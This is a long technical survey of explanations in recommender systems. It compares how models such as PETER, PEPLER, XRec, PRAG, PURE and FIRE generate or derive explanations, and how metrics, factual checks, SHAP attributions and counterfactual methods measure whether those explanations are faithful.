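Suppose PETER predicts five stars for a hotel mainly because the guest gives almost every hotel five stars, and the guest's real review praises the pool. The text "the pool is lovely" would have the same low loss whether the prediction came from the guest's rating habits, the hotel's general popularity, or something the model had learned about guests who like pools. So training can't favour the faithful explanation, though the text might still be faithful by chance.

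PETER computes the rating and the text from the same user and item identifiers, so whatever raises the rating could also influence the text. But the quality of the text is no evidence of such a connection. When Li and colleagues removed the rating loss on the TripAdvisor data, the typical rating error rose from 0.81 to 3.23 stars, which makes the predictions useless on a five-star scale. Yet the explanations were just as similar to real reviews as before, and slightly more varied. PETER could therefore imitate reviews equally well without being able to predict ratings, though this doesn't prove that rating and text were unconnected in the complete model.

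PEPLER needs only a user and an item to write an explanation, and Li and colleagues present it as compatible with any recommender that uses identifiers. If a travel site replaced its recommender and the new one picked the same hotel for a different reason, PEPLER's explanation would not change. One version of PEPLER also predicted ratings, using matrix factorisation (the latent factor method), but its ratings were poor at the setting that gave the best text. Li and colleagues suggested that companies take their predictions from another recommender instead, which would mean that the model explaining a recommendation was not the one that scored it.

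XRec has a better claim to faithfulness, because its language model receives the same lists of numbers that LightGCN uses for scoring. Inserting them into every layer also brought the generated text closer to the target text. But training rewards the adapter only for helping to predict the target text. If LightGCN recommends a restaurant because similar users went there, but the target text is about how good the noodles are, the adapter learns to make "noodles" more probable. Ma and colleagues also report that XRec did about as well for users who were not in the training data as for those who were. This is useful for a new service, but it suggests that XRec can score well without detailed information about a user's behaviour.

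Even an accurate prediction of Ana's review could be factual and preference-consistent without being faithful. A review gives a customer's reasons for liking something after trying it, whereas the recommender chose the item beforehand, using other evidence. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object in *FIRE* that learning explanations from reviews confuses the user's opinion with the system's reasoning, and they propose a method that begins by analysing the recommender's calculation.

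Sani and colleagues collected outputs that clearly show the difference between a review and an explanation. For a film, PETER produced "i 'm not a big fan of mel gibson" and broke off a few words later. For a restaurant, a later model called CIER produced "we ordered the drunken noodles and pad thai". Such sentences are normal in reviews, where people report their experiences, but they make no sense as explanations from a system that has had no such experiences.

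### Measuring resemblance and variety

Researchers mostly graded these models by comparing each generated explanation with the sentence from the user's real review or a rewritten version of it. They also measured how much the explanations varied and which features they mentioned.

| Measure | Calculation | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of the generated words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for text that is too short | Higher |
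| ROUGE | Overlap in words or phrases, as a share of the reference (recall), of the generated text (precision), or as a combination of the two | Higher |
| BERTScore | Similarity between the words of the two texts, using number lists from the language model BERT that reflect each word's context | Higher |
| Unique sentence ratio | Number of distinct sentences divided by number of sentences generated | Higher |
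| Feature matching ratio | Share of explanations that mention the feature in the reference | Higher |
| Feature coverage ratio | Number of distinct features in all the explanations, divided by the number in the dataset | Higher |
| Feature diversity | Average number of features that two explanations have in common | Lower |

BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 counts phrases of up to four words. If the reference is "the swimming pool is fantastic", the generated texts "the pool is amazing" and "the pool is filthy" get the same scores. Three of the four words in each text occur in the reference, so BLEU-1 is 0.75 before the penalty for length. Each text contains three of the reference's five words, so ROUGE's recall for single words is 0.60.

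Sani and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. One reference praises a rooftop bar's view of the skyline at sunset. A reasonable paraphrase, about watching the sun "dip behind the city from the top floor lounge", gets a BLEU score of 0.00. Another reference is "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view". The scrambled version "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" gets a BERTScore of 0.94, although it is ungrammatical and swaps the adjectives. These two examples show that a good sentence can score low and an unreadable one can score high, but not how often this happens.

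Ma and colleagues had already rejected BLEU and ROUGE for XRec because these measures miss paraphrases. They used BERTScore and several other measures of meaning, including a similarity score computed by GPT-3.5. Since GPT-3.5 had also written the reference explanations, that score may partly reflect how closely a text matches GPT-3.5's style.

PETER predicted little about individual customers, as measured by the feature matching ratio, the share of explanations that mention the feature in the real review. On TripAdvisor, the ratio was 7% for PETER and 4% for the ordinary Transformer, which wrote the same sentence for everyone. On Amazon, the figures were 12% and 10%. A variant called PETER+ reached 89% on TripAdvisor, but it received a feature for each test case as an extra input. This would be useful when a customer asks about a hotel's breakfast, for example, but it doesn't show that the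 model could predict what the customer cared about without being given a feature.

Li and colleagues also relied on these scores instead of testing PEPLER's explanations on people. They argued that participants in an earlier survey had found another model's explanations useful, that PETER had beaten that model on the automatic measures, and that PEPLER's explanations would therefore be useful if it beat PETER. This argument works only if the measures track usefulness. They can't track faithfulness, because none of them uses information about how the recommender reached its output. They also don't check whether a statement is true of the item, which other researchers have since tested statement by statement.

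### The same sentence for thousands of guests

PETER's context loss stopped it from generating the same sentence for every user, but its explanations remained repetitive. When Sani and colleagues reran the models, PETER's unique sentence ratio on TripAdvisor was 0.08, compared with 0.98 for the real reviews. The test set has about 32,000 guest-hotel pairs, so PETER generated only about 2,600 different sentences.

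| Source of the text | TripAdvisor | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PETER | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| PEPLER (with matrix factorisation) | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| CIER | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The older models had the same fault. In two examples from the PEPLER paper by Li and colleagues, one real review praises a hotel's pool and the other calls a hotel one of the finest in Europe. NRT wrote "the hotel is located in a great location" for both. Att2Seq also used the same sentence for both, a longer one about being in the heart of the city.

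Sani and colleagues blame the lists of numbers that represent users and items, which the models learn from too little data to capture fine differences. The way the models choose words probably makes this worse, because PETER and PEPLER always pick the most probable next word. If a model estimates that 30% of guests would mention the location and that no other subject would reach 10%, it will write about the location every time, even though most guests would write about something else. Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities would give more variety, but it wouldn't make the model better at predicting what a particular guest would say.

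A high ratio of unique sentences doesn't prove that the explanations are good. ACMLM, a model based on BERT, scored 0.94 on TripAdvisor while producing text such as "swimming pool swimming pools pool strip beach area". XRec's ratio was almost exactly 1, which Ma and colleagues present as a breakthrough in personalisation. But two sentences count as different if a single word differs, so rewording the same reason raises the ratio as much as giving a new one.

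Repetition is a fault, but a repetitive explanation can still be faithful. In Oshchepkov and Tommasel's study, the fixed template was faithful to the popularity-based recommender, while the varied, personal explanations were not.

### Text that contradicts the rating

An explanation can also contradict the recommender's output, which is easier to detect than misstating its causes. In *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023) found that PETER+ generated the explanation "the cast is very good" for a predicted rating of 1, and "the parking lot is always full" for a predicted 5. A reader who saw the rating with the explanation would have reason to doubt both.

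Raczyński and colleagues took 200 random cases from each of the three datasets, and two people judged whether the text and rating agreed. A rating of 5 required purely positive text, and a rating of 1 required purely negative text. PETER+'s text and rating agreed in 65% of cases on Yelp, 60% on Amazon and 82.5% on TripAdvisor.

Part of the problem was the training data. When the same people compared the real review sentences with the real ratings, they found that only 70% to 74% of the sentences agreed with the rating. A five-star review can contain a complaint about parking, and the automatic method that selected one sentence from each review sometimes picked the complaint. A model that imitated these sentences perfectly would contradict the rating in more than a quarter of cases.

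PETER's design also contributed, because it predicts the rating and the text side by side, whereas NRT gave the predicted rating to the text generator. Att2Seq takes the rating as an input, and when Dong and colleagues tested it, the tone of its best version matched the rating in 93% of 300 generated reviews. Their test used whole reviews and left out three-star ratings, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures for PETER+, but it suggests that a generator is more likely to get the tone right when the rating is one of its inputs.

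Raczyński and colleagues tried a different repair. Their model, CER, keeps the design of PETER+ and adds a second rating predictor, which works from the explanation. A fourth term in the loss penalises disagreement between the two predictors:

Coherence loss = (predicted rating − rating estimated from the explanation)²

The idea is that a reader should be able to guess the rating from a good explanation. If the main predictor gives 2 stars, this term is 9 when the text reads like 5 stars and 0.25 when it reads like 2.5.

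| Share of explanations that agree with the rating | Yelp | Amazon | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ | 65% | 60% | 82.5% |
| CER | 68% | 63.5% | 89% |
| Real review sentences | 73.5% | 70% | 74% |

CER improved agreement on all three datasets without making the ratings noticeably less accurate. But the gains on Yelp and Amazon are small enough to be due to chance, with only 200 cases each. For a larger test, Raczyński and colleagues trained ten copies of an automatic classifier on the human judgements. The average agreement rate across these copies was also higher for CER on Yelp, by 1.3 percentage points, and on Amazon, by 0.3. On TripAdvisor, where the human judges had found the largest gain, it was higher for PETER+. The classifier is not very reliable, since its ten copies gave estimates of PETER+'s agreement rate on Amazon that ranged from 37% to 89%.

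One possible reason for the modest gain is that the second predictor uses the Transformer's internal values at the positions of the words, and these already contain information about the user and the item. The predictor could estimate the rating partly from that information, so training would do less to make the words themselves reflect the rating.

The high figures on TripAdvisor are also partly due to the data. About 78% of the ratings there are positive, so a model that always predicted a high rating and always wrote praise would seldom contradict itself. Sani and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range of predicted ratings, using a separate classifier to score the tone of each explanation. Most of the models they tested, including PETER and PEPLER, failed to match tone to rating across the range. CIER, whose designers had tried to align the two, also did poorly.

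A faithful explanation must match the predicted rating in tone, but that is far from sufficient. Raczyński and colleagues acknowledge that CER's explanations may be factually wrong or fail to give the cause of the rating. If CER predicts five stars for a hotel, "the staff is very friendly" matches in tone, but so would almost any compliment copied from a review of another hotel.

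## Tying explanations to facts about the item and the user

An explanation that copies praise from a review of another hotel can fit the predicted rating and still do harm. If a guest books a room because the explanation mentions a pool, and the hotel has no pool, the guest has wasted money and part of a holiday. A mistake about why the hotel ranked first would have done much less harm. On the second approach, an explanation should therefore above all be true of the item and relevant to the user.

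A practical advantage of this view is that people can check such statements and act on them. The guest can look for the pool on the hotel's website, or skip the hotel if pools don't matter to them. Customers have no similar way to check a claim about the ranking model. A true statement about the pool also remains just as useful if the travel site replaces that model.

### Checking statements one at a time

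BLEU and BERTScore compare whole texts, so they don't show which claims in an explanation are supported. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested the claims separately. They used Amazon reviews from five categories: toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones. For each category they chose ten topics, such as fit or material for clothes. They then prompted the language model Llama 3 to extract statements from each review, each expressing one opinion about one aspect of the product, and to label them as positive, negative or neutral.

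In one of their examples, a customer reviews a sweater bought as a gift. The review yields three statements: the design is really cute (positive), the material feels cheap (negative), and the sweater runs true to size (neutral). These statements omit the gift and the customer's history with the brand. A fixed template then joins them into a reference explanation.

Another language model, Llama 3.1, scores how well one text supports a statement from the other. If the generated explanation contains *n* statements and the reference contains *m*, the two measures are:

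Statement precision = (1/*n*) × sum of the scores of the generated statements, each checked against the reference

Statement recall = (1/*m*) × sum of the scores of the reference statements, each checked against the generated explanation

Suppose a model generates four statements about the sweater, and the judge gives 1 for support and 0 otherwise.

| Generated statement | What the review says | Score |
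|---|---|---|
| The design is cute | The same | 1 |
| It fits true to size | The same | 1 |
| The material feels luxurious | The material feels cheap | 0 |
| It is warm | Nothing about warmth | 0 |

Precision is 2/4, or 50%. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the generated text covers the design and the size but not the cheap material.

Kabongo and Guigue tested six review-trained generators: Att2Seq, NRT, PETER, CER, PEPLER and XRec. Average precision ranged from 4.38% (NRT on toys) to 32.88% (XRec on sports equipment), and recall ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%. Yet BERTScores were between 0.81 and 0.90, which would normally suggest that the explanations were close to the references. The template probably accounts for part of this gap. Every reference uses the same stock phrases, such as "The user would appreciate this product because", so a model can raise its similarity score by learning them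 without learning anything about the product.

As a second check, Kabongo and Guigue used a smaller model to estimate the probability that one statement implies another, and compared the statements pair by pair. Precision was again low, between 4.66% and 24.80%, but the ranking of the models changed. XRec had the highest precision in four categories on the first check and the lowest in the same four on the second. The results therefore give little basis for choosing between the models.

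### True statements that the reviewer left out

The main objection to these figures is that each reference comes from one customer's review. The sweater in the example may well be warm, and other customers may have said so, but the statement scores zero because this customer didn't mention it. Such cases are probably common, since a single review contained about five statements on average, while the average product had between 51 and 85 across all its reviews, counting repetitions.

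Statement precision therefore depends partly on whether a model guesses what one customer will choose to mention. Kabongo and Guigue partly intend this, since they describe factuality as accurately reflecting the user's preferences as expressed in reviews. But that definition combines being factually correct with matching the user's preferences, so a low score doesn't show which of the two has failed. It would help to know how a second customer's genuine review of the same product would score, because if it reached only 30%, XRec's 33% would look respectable.

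The objection doesn't apply to statements that contradict the review. When Kabongo and Guigue subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of support, XRec's average precision was slightly below zero in four of the five categories, so some of its statements must have contradicted what the customer wrote.

A more lenient test accepts an explanation if it agrees with any customer's review of the product. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied such a test to films, hotels and restaurants in *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation*. Explanations from Att2Seq, NRT, PETER and PEPLER still passed only 10.0% to 44.5% of the time, so the narrow reference is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores.

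The paper describes this test as checking whether the explanation implies a review, but a review supports an explanation only if the review implies it. As described, the test would pass "the hotel has a heated rooftop pool" if a guest had written only that the hotel has a pool. It could also fail a true explanation if every review was too long for the explanation to imply all of it. The percentages are best read as rough comparisons between systems.

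### Retrieving past reviews

Xie and colleagues also suggest why these generators invent things. A genuine review may mention something that no other review of the same product does, such as the lamp by a hotel bed. A model trained to reproduce that review has no evidence for the lamp, so it can lower its loss only by guessing. Their system, PRAG, avoids this by finding relevant reviews and then answering a question from them.

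1. PRAG converts every past review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small Transformer reads the lists for the user's other reviews and for other people's reviews of the item. It predicts the list for the review this user would write, and the system also uses this prediction to estimate the rating.
3. PRAG subtracts the average of its predictions for a batch of other users or items, which removes what would apply to all of them. It then retrieves the existing reviews closest to what is left.
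4. A language model turns the predicted review into a few keywords.
5. A question-answering model reads the retrieved reviews and answers "what was great?" or "what was not good?", guided by the keywords. The choice of question depends on whether the personal part of the predicted rating is positive or negative.

On the any-review test, PRAG passed 88.8% of the time for films, 80.1% for hotels and 86.2% for restaurants. Xie and colleagues also built a summariser that read reviews found by the same retriever, but trained it to reproduce a missing review. It passed only 29.5% to 49.0% of the time, so retrieval alone doesn't explain PRAG's results. PRAG's question-answering model was trained on examples in which the answer was in the text, so it was less likely to guess.

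PRAG's explanations still don't show what moved the rating. In step 2, PRAG weights each review, and those weights would be some evidence of which reviews mattered. But the explanation draws on reviews that resemble the predicted review, regardless of weight.

Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026), in *Rank, Don't Generate*, propose ranking statements taken from reviews and showing the top few as the explanation, instead of writing new text. When all the candidates come from reviews of the recommended item, the system cannot invent a claim. It can still repeat a customer's mistake, or pick "runs small" when other customers found the item true to size. When the candidates come from reviews of every product, the protection against invented claims is lost too, because a statement about one toy can appear in the explanation for another.

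Choosing statements for a particular user was difficult. Kabongo and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the user had made that statement about the item. When the candidates were limited to statements about the item, a simple method based on how popular statements were in the user's own history matched or beat the leading trained model. On toys, the simple method led by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct statements near the top of a list of ten. Limiting the candidates keeps explanations close to the evidence, but the models still had little success learning which true statements each user would care about.

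### Retrieving from a graph of users and items

*G-Refer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses purchase records as well as text. It represents the records as a graph, with users and items as points and each purchase as a link.

G-Refer searches this graph in two ways. The first uses a neural network that Li and colleagues train to predict which users and items will be linked. Given a recommendation, the search learns a weight for each type of link, so that the highly weighted links preserve the network's prediction. It then keeps the two best paths, favouring short ones and avoiding points with very many links. In the paper's example, one viewer has watched *Iron Man*, and a second has watched both *Iron Man* and *Doctor Strange*. The path runs through the second viewer to explain why the first might like *Doctor Strange*.

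The second search compares written profiles to find two users and two items similar to the user and item in question. G-Refer turns the results of both searches into text and adds them to a prompt. A language model fine-tuned on explanations derived from reviews then writes the explanation. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues kept only the 30% of examples whose explanations were hardest to predict from the profiles alone, to encourage the model to use the retrieved material.

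Compared with XRec, G-Refer raised BERTScore recall by 0.05 to 0.09 and lowered precision by 0.01 to 0.03. Five researchers who compared explanations for 20 cases from each dataset also preferred G-Refer's. But when Li and colleagues removed the retrieved material, G-Refer kept more than half of its improvement over XRec in the combined BERTScore on both datasets they tested. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the newer language model or the training.

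None of this shows whether retrieval made the explanations more factual, and one published example suggests that it doesn't always. G-Refer's explanation for recommending a beer bar refers to "unique brews like the hazy IPA", but neither the profiles nor the retrieved text mentions a hazy IPA.

Another example shows how evidence can be lost when the explanation is written. A user in Philadelphia is recommended a frozen yogurt shop. The path runs from the user to a skincare shop, another of its customers, a restaurant with vegan dishes, a customer of that restaurant who likes frozen yogurt, and finally the yogurt shop. The explanation praises the variety of flavours and the chance to mix them, which could have come from the shop's profile alone. It leaves out the other customers and both intermediate businesses, so the user never learns about the path, even if it explains the network's prediction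 well.

### Choosing facts that match the user's tastes

Wang argues that retrieval tends to favour common facts that give little information about a particular user. Wang's proposed system, PURE, selects the evidence before a language model starts writing. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director.

Wang's formal definition of preference inconsistency has a counterpart for factual errors:

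| Failure | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | Some feature *f* in *F*<sub>gen</sub> is not in *F*<sub>item</sub> |
| Preference inconsistency | Some feature *f* in *F*<sub>gen</sub> is not in *F*<sub>hist</sub>, and *g*(*f*) < τ |

Here *F*<sub>gen</sub> is the set of features the explanation mentions, *F*<sub>item</sub> the item's recorded attributes, and *F*<sub>hist</sub> the features the user has liked before. *g*(*f*) is the user's true liking for a feature, and τ is the minimum liking that makes the feature a valid reason. The second part of the preference condition allows an explanation to cite a feature the user has never encountered but would enjoy. Under the factual condition, a true feature that is missing from the records counts as a hallucination, which is a milder version of the problem with single reviews.

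To find evidence, PURE looks for paths that connect an item in the user's history to the recommended item. It gives each path *p* a score:

*S*(*p*) = similarity of the path to the user's interests × average specificity of the points on the path

PURE estimates the user's interests from the items in the user's history, giving more weight to those that resemble the recommended item. The specificity of each point is a weighted sum:

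Specificity = 0.27 × rarity + 0.31 × focus + 0.42 × match with the user's interests

A point's rarity falls as it gains links. Its focus is higher when its neighbours are about similar subjects.

Suppose two paths lead from *Casino Royale* to *The Bourne Identity*, one through "thriller" and the other through "espionage". Both have a similarity of 0.6 to Ana's interests, but their average specificities are 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying similarity by specificity gives scores of 0.18 and 0.42, so PURE ranks the espionage path higher. It selects five paths, lowering the score of any path that resembles one already chosen, and the language model uses those five to write the explanation.

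Wang tested PURE on books, films and television, and Yelp businesses, using the same underlying language model for every system. The first figure in each cell below is the average share of mentioned features that the item lacked, according to the records. The second is the average share of mentioned features that failed the preference test.

| System | Books | Films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
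| PEPLER | 41.1% / 55.5% | 35.5% / 49.5% | 52.6% / 46.7% |
| G-Refer | 11.2% / 45.5% | 9.5% / 31.5% | 18.6% / 55.2% |
| PURE, direct facts only | 9.1% / 34.5% | 8.8% / 29.5% | 6.8% / 39.5% |
| PURE | 9.8% / 16.8% | 8.2% / 14.5% | 7.3% / 12.1% |

It makes sense to separate the two failures because G-Refer seldom mentioned features that a book lacked, but nearly half of the features it mentioned failed the preference test. Limiting PURE to facts directly linked to the item barely changed how often it mentioned features the item lacked, but at least doubled how often the features it mentioned failed the preference test. Longer paths, which can pass through related items, seem to help PURE find reasons that suit the user.

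To estimate the unobservable *g*, Wang converts the features each user has praised in past reviews into lists of numbers and averages them. A new feature passes if its similarity to that average is above 0.4. This can fail for someone with varied tastes, because the average for a fan of horror films and children's cartoons may be far from both. Wang avoids a single average inside PURE for this reason, but uses one in the test.

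The test may also favour PURE, even though Wang kept the test out of training. PURE selects paths partly because they resemble the user's history, and the test passes features that resemble that history, although the two calculate resemblance differently.

Wang compared the test with human judgement. Fifteen graduate students assessed 450 pairs of explanations from PURE and G-Refer, with three students judging which explanation in each pair suited the user better. Their majority verdicts agreed with the test in 74.5% to 84.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is encouraging, but the students were also estimating the users' tastes, from summaries of their past reviews, and the users themselves might have disagreed.

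### Training a separate explainer

PRAG and G-Refer at least use some of the information behind a predicted rating or link. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) deliberately separates the explainer from the recommender. Any recommender can choose the item, and the explainer receives only that item and the user's history.

The "Oracle" is FLAN-T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters (numbers learned in training). It receives a user's viewing history, a film, and instructions to write a short, persuasive explanation that links the film's genre, director, actors or theme to patterns in the history. Zhang used these explanations to train the "Prism", a model with 140 million parameters that also learns a list of numbers for each user. The Prism writes an explanation in about 0.19 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for the Oracle.

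The smaller model also made fewer obvious mistakes. For a user who had watched *E.T.* and *Star Wars*, the Oracle explained *Back to the Future* by calling it an adaptation of *The Wizard of Oz*. The Prism correctly called it a 1985 science fiction film and linked it to the user's interest in 1980s science fiction. Thirty graduate students rated how well the explanations were grounded in users' histories, a quality Zhang calls faithfulness. On the film data, the Prism averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the Oracle 2.92. Zhang suggests that the small model had too little capacity to copy the Oracle's odder errors and learned its more regular patterns instead. This is plausible, but Zhang has not yet tested it by varying the model's size.

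Zhang tested the Prism with different recommenders by giving it three films for the same user, whose history featured satire and dark comedy. The explanation for *Desperately Seeking Susan*, which came from the user's actual record, included a taste for satirical themes. The explanation for *American Beauty*, chosen for its popularity, included only that the film was a comedy. The explanation for *Seven Samurai*, chosen at random, incorrectly described the film as "a comedy about sex and relationships."

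Zhang counts the last answer as a success, because the explanation exposes a bad recommendation. But a user who doesn't know Kurosawa's film about samurai defending a village would see a confident, false description and no sign of the error. The test also changed both the film and the method of choosing it. For any one film, the Prism, like PEPLER, receives the same input whichever recommender chose it.

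### A true and personal reason that did not drive the ranking

Ana's explanation, "Because it is set in Paris, like *Amélie*", could meet every standard of this approach. A film database would confirm the setting, and a customer's review might mention it. A knowledge graph with film locations would contain a path from *Amélie* through Paris to *The Bourne Identity*. PURE might rate that path highly because Paris is more specific than "thriller" and Ana has watched two films set there.

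The sentence would still wrongly credit *Amélie* for the ranking. The checks compare an explanation with reviews, item records or the user's past, so they would miss this error. Deleting *Amélie* from Ana's history and running the recommender again would reveal it.

The error would matter if Ana grew tired of Paris and deleted *Amélie* to get different suggestions, because *The Bourne Identity* would then lead by even more. The true part of the explanation could make this mistake more likely, since Ana can confirm that both films are set in Paris and may reasonably assume that the rest is true.

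Zhang proposes as future work that the recommender give the explainer evidence such as the user actions that mattered most. In Ana's case, the explainer would receive the title of the recommended film, along with *Casino Royale* and its contribution to the score.

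## Analysing the trained recommender, then putting the result into words

Under the third approach, an explanation should start with an analysis of the model that made the choice. A program measures what drove the output, and a language model then only turns the measurements into prose. Giving a language model *Casino Royale* and its contribution to the score is a small example of this approach.

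This approach lets a company keep its most accurate recommender, however opaque, and add the analysis afterwards. Anyone who has the measurements can also check the prose against them. But the analysis may misdescribe the recommender, and the verbaliser may misdescribe the analysis.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

One of the most popular analyses is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It divides a model's output among its inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

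Imagine adding Ana's films to an empty history one at a time and noting how much each one raises the score of *The Bourne Identity*. A film's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the films could arrive. For a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

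Here *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output when *i* is added next.

Ana's recommender adds up similarities, so each film contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which films are added. The Shapley values for the score of *The Bourne Identity* are 0.50 for *Casino Royale*, 0.30 for *Mission: Impossible*, 0.15 for *Amélie* and 0.05 for *Ratatouille*. The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose another recommender gave *The Bourne Identity* a bonus of 0.30 for anyone who had watched both *Casino Royale* and *Mission: Impossible*. *Casino Royale* would add 0.50 if it came before *Mission: Impossible* and 0.80 if it came after, so its value would be 0.65. *Mission: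 Impossible* would get 0.45, so each film would receive half the bonus.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output into a sum of contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output (local accuracy), and an absent input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its contribution must not fall (consistency). Some methods already in use failed the consistency condition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that an earlier method for models made of decision trees could give an input less credit after the model changed to rely on it more.

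SHAP is less definitive than this uniqueness suggests, because the user still has to decide what "absent" means. The figures above use "not watched" as the baseline, but implementations often compare with an average over other cases. Suppose 60% of all users have watched *Casino Royale* and 10% have watched *Mission: Impossible*. Against the average user, *Casino Royale* contributes 0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20 and *Mission: Impossible* contributes 0.30 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.27, so the order of importance reverses. Both sets of numbers are correct for their own baselines. "Not watched" suits Ana better if she wants to know what deleting a film would do.

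The analyst must also choose which output to divide into contributions. If it is the lead of *The Bourne Identity* over *Midnight in Paris*, the contributions are the differences in Ana's table: 0.45 for *Casino Royale*, 0.25 for *Mission: Impossible*, and −0.20 each for *Amélie* and *Ratatouille*. A verbaliser that received the three largest contributions to the score could write "because you watched *Casino Royale*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Amélie*". This would report the analysis of the score accurately, even though *Amélie* reduced the film's lead over *Midnight in Paris*. A score and a ranking can therefore need different explanations. *RankingSHAP* (2024) likewise objects to explaining the score of a single search result, because that analysis ignores the other documents. It proposes attributing the order of the whole list instead.

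### FIRE: from attributions to a sentence

Sani and colleagues built FIRE as an alternative to imitating reviews. It still uses reviews, but as data for the recommender:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each review in the training data and lists the user's needs and the item's features. A review that praises a "nice selection of hot and cold dishes" yields a desire for variety in dining and a diverse food offering.
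2. A clustering program groups similar phrases. For each group, every user and every item gets two numbers, which are how often their reviews mention it and the total of the ratings in those reviews.
3. XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative.
4. SHAP calculates each number's contribution to the prediction, and FIRE selects the largest contributions, whether positive or negative.
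5. GPT-4.1-mini receives the names of the corresponding groups and the predicted opinion. It writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words that uses at most five features and links a need to a feature.

XGBoost predicted opinions about as well as the neural systems. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 on TripAdvisor, 0.72 on Amazon and 0.65 on Yelp. The best scores among the other systems were 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. But FIRE explains only its own recommender. A travel site that wanted such explanations would have to adopt FIRE's model, or compute attributions for its existing model and find readable names for the inputs.

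Sani and colleagues evaluated the text with alignment scores. They used a language model to extract the need and the feature from the user's real review and from the generated explanation, then counted how often the review and the explanation matched on each. The first figure in each cell is the score for needs and the second is for features.

| System | TripAdvisor | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
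| PETER | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.17 |
| PRAG | 0.46 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.29 |
| FIRE | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.26 |

FIRE did best on TripAdvisor and Amazon. On Yelp, PRAG, which answers questions from retrieved reviews, did as well as FIRE on needs and better on features. FIRE's explanations can mention up to five features, while PETER's often mention one, which probably gives FIRE more chances of a match.

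Sani and colleagues present these scores as evidence of faithfulness, but neither side of the comparison includes the recommender. If XGBoost predicted a positive opinion because of a hotel's location and the guest then wrote about breakfast, a faithful explanation would score zero. The scores confuse the user's opinion with the system's reasoning, which Sani and colleagues criticise in earlier work. The case for FIRE's faithfulness therefore rests mainly on its design, which has gaps.

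Sani and colleagues list the names of the influential features, the predicted opinion and the desired structure as the prompt's contents, but not the sign of each contribution. If the prompt leaves out the signs, it doesn't show which features supported the prediction. Suppose a hotel's poor soundproofing lowers the chance of a positive opinion, but its location outweighs this. Both could be among the top features, and the verbaliser might describe both as strengths.

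Replacing a number with the name of its group can also lose information. For example, the number might be how often guests mention cleanliness. If they mostly mention it when a room is dirty, a low count could raise the prediction. But the verbaliser would receive only a name such as "cleanliness", and might write that guests praise the clean rooms.

The explanation must also link a need to a feature, but SHAP only gives each input a number, which doesn't establish that a particular feature satisfied a particular need. When all the influential inputs concern the user, the explanation mentions no feature of the hotel, and Sani and colleagues count this as a failure. But that explanation may be faithful, in which case adding a feature to complete the sentence would make it less so.

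### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation avoids some of these choices, because it starts from the change in the recommendation. If *H* is the user's history and top(*H*) is the recommended item, the explanation is the smallest subset *C* of *H* for which:

top(*H* without *C*) ≠ top(*H*)

Checking every subset quickly becomes impossible, since a history of 50 films has more than a thousand trillion subsets. PRINCE, by Ghazimatin and colleagues, finds the smallest set efficiently for one family of recommenders. These recommenders represent users, items, reviews and categories as a network and simulate a visitor who starts at the user, follows links at random and regularly jumps back to the start. The item the visitor reaches most often ranks first. For each possible replacement item, PRINCE calculates how much each of the user's actions adds to the top item's lead over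 the replacement. It then removes the actions with the largest effects until the replacement overtakes the top item. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that this finds a smallest set. On Ana's data, the same procedure would stop after removing *Casino Royale*.

With five candidates considered for first place, PRINCE's sets averaged 3.4 actions on Amazon data and 1.7 on data from Goodreads, a site for book readers. One explanation for a baby stroller contained a single action, a high rating for a storage unit in the "Baby" category. Without that rating, the shopper would have seen a Google Chromecast instead. A simpler method explained the stroller's score rather than its ranking, by removing the actions that contributed most to that score. This produced an odd explanation, which needed five actions and started with a rating and a review of men's hair paste.

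PRINCE depends on the mathematics of random walks, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, developed ACCENT for those. It removes films from the training data, which changes what the network has learned as well as the history it receives. Retraining the network for every possible set would take too long, so ACCENT estimates the effect of each removal from the network's gradients, which describe how small changes in its learned numbers affect its errors. The influence of film *z* on the gap between the recommended item and a replacement is:

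Influence(*z*) = gap before removing *z* − gap after removing *z*

ACCENT adds films to the set, largest influence first, until their combined influence exceeds the gap.

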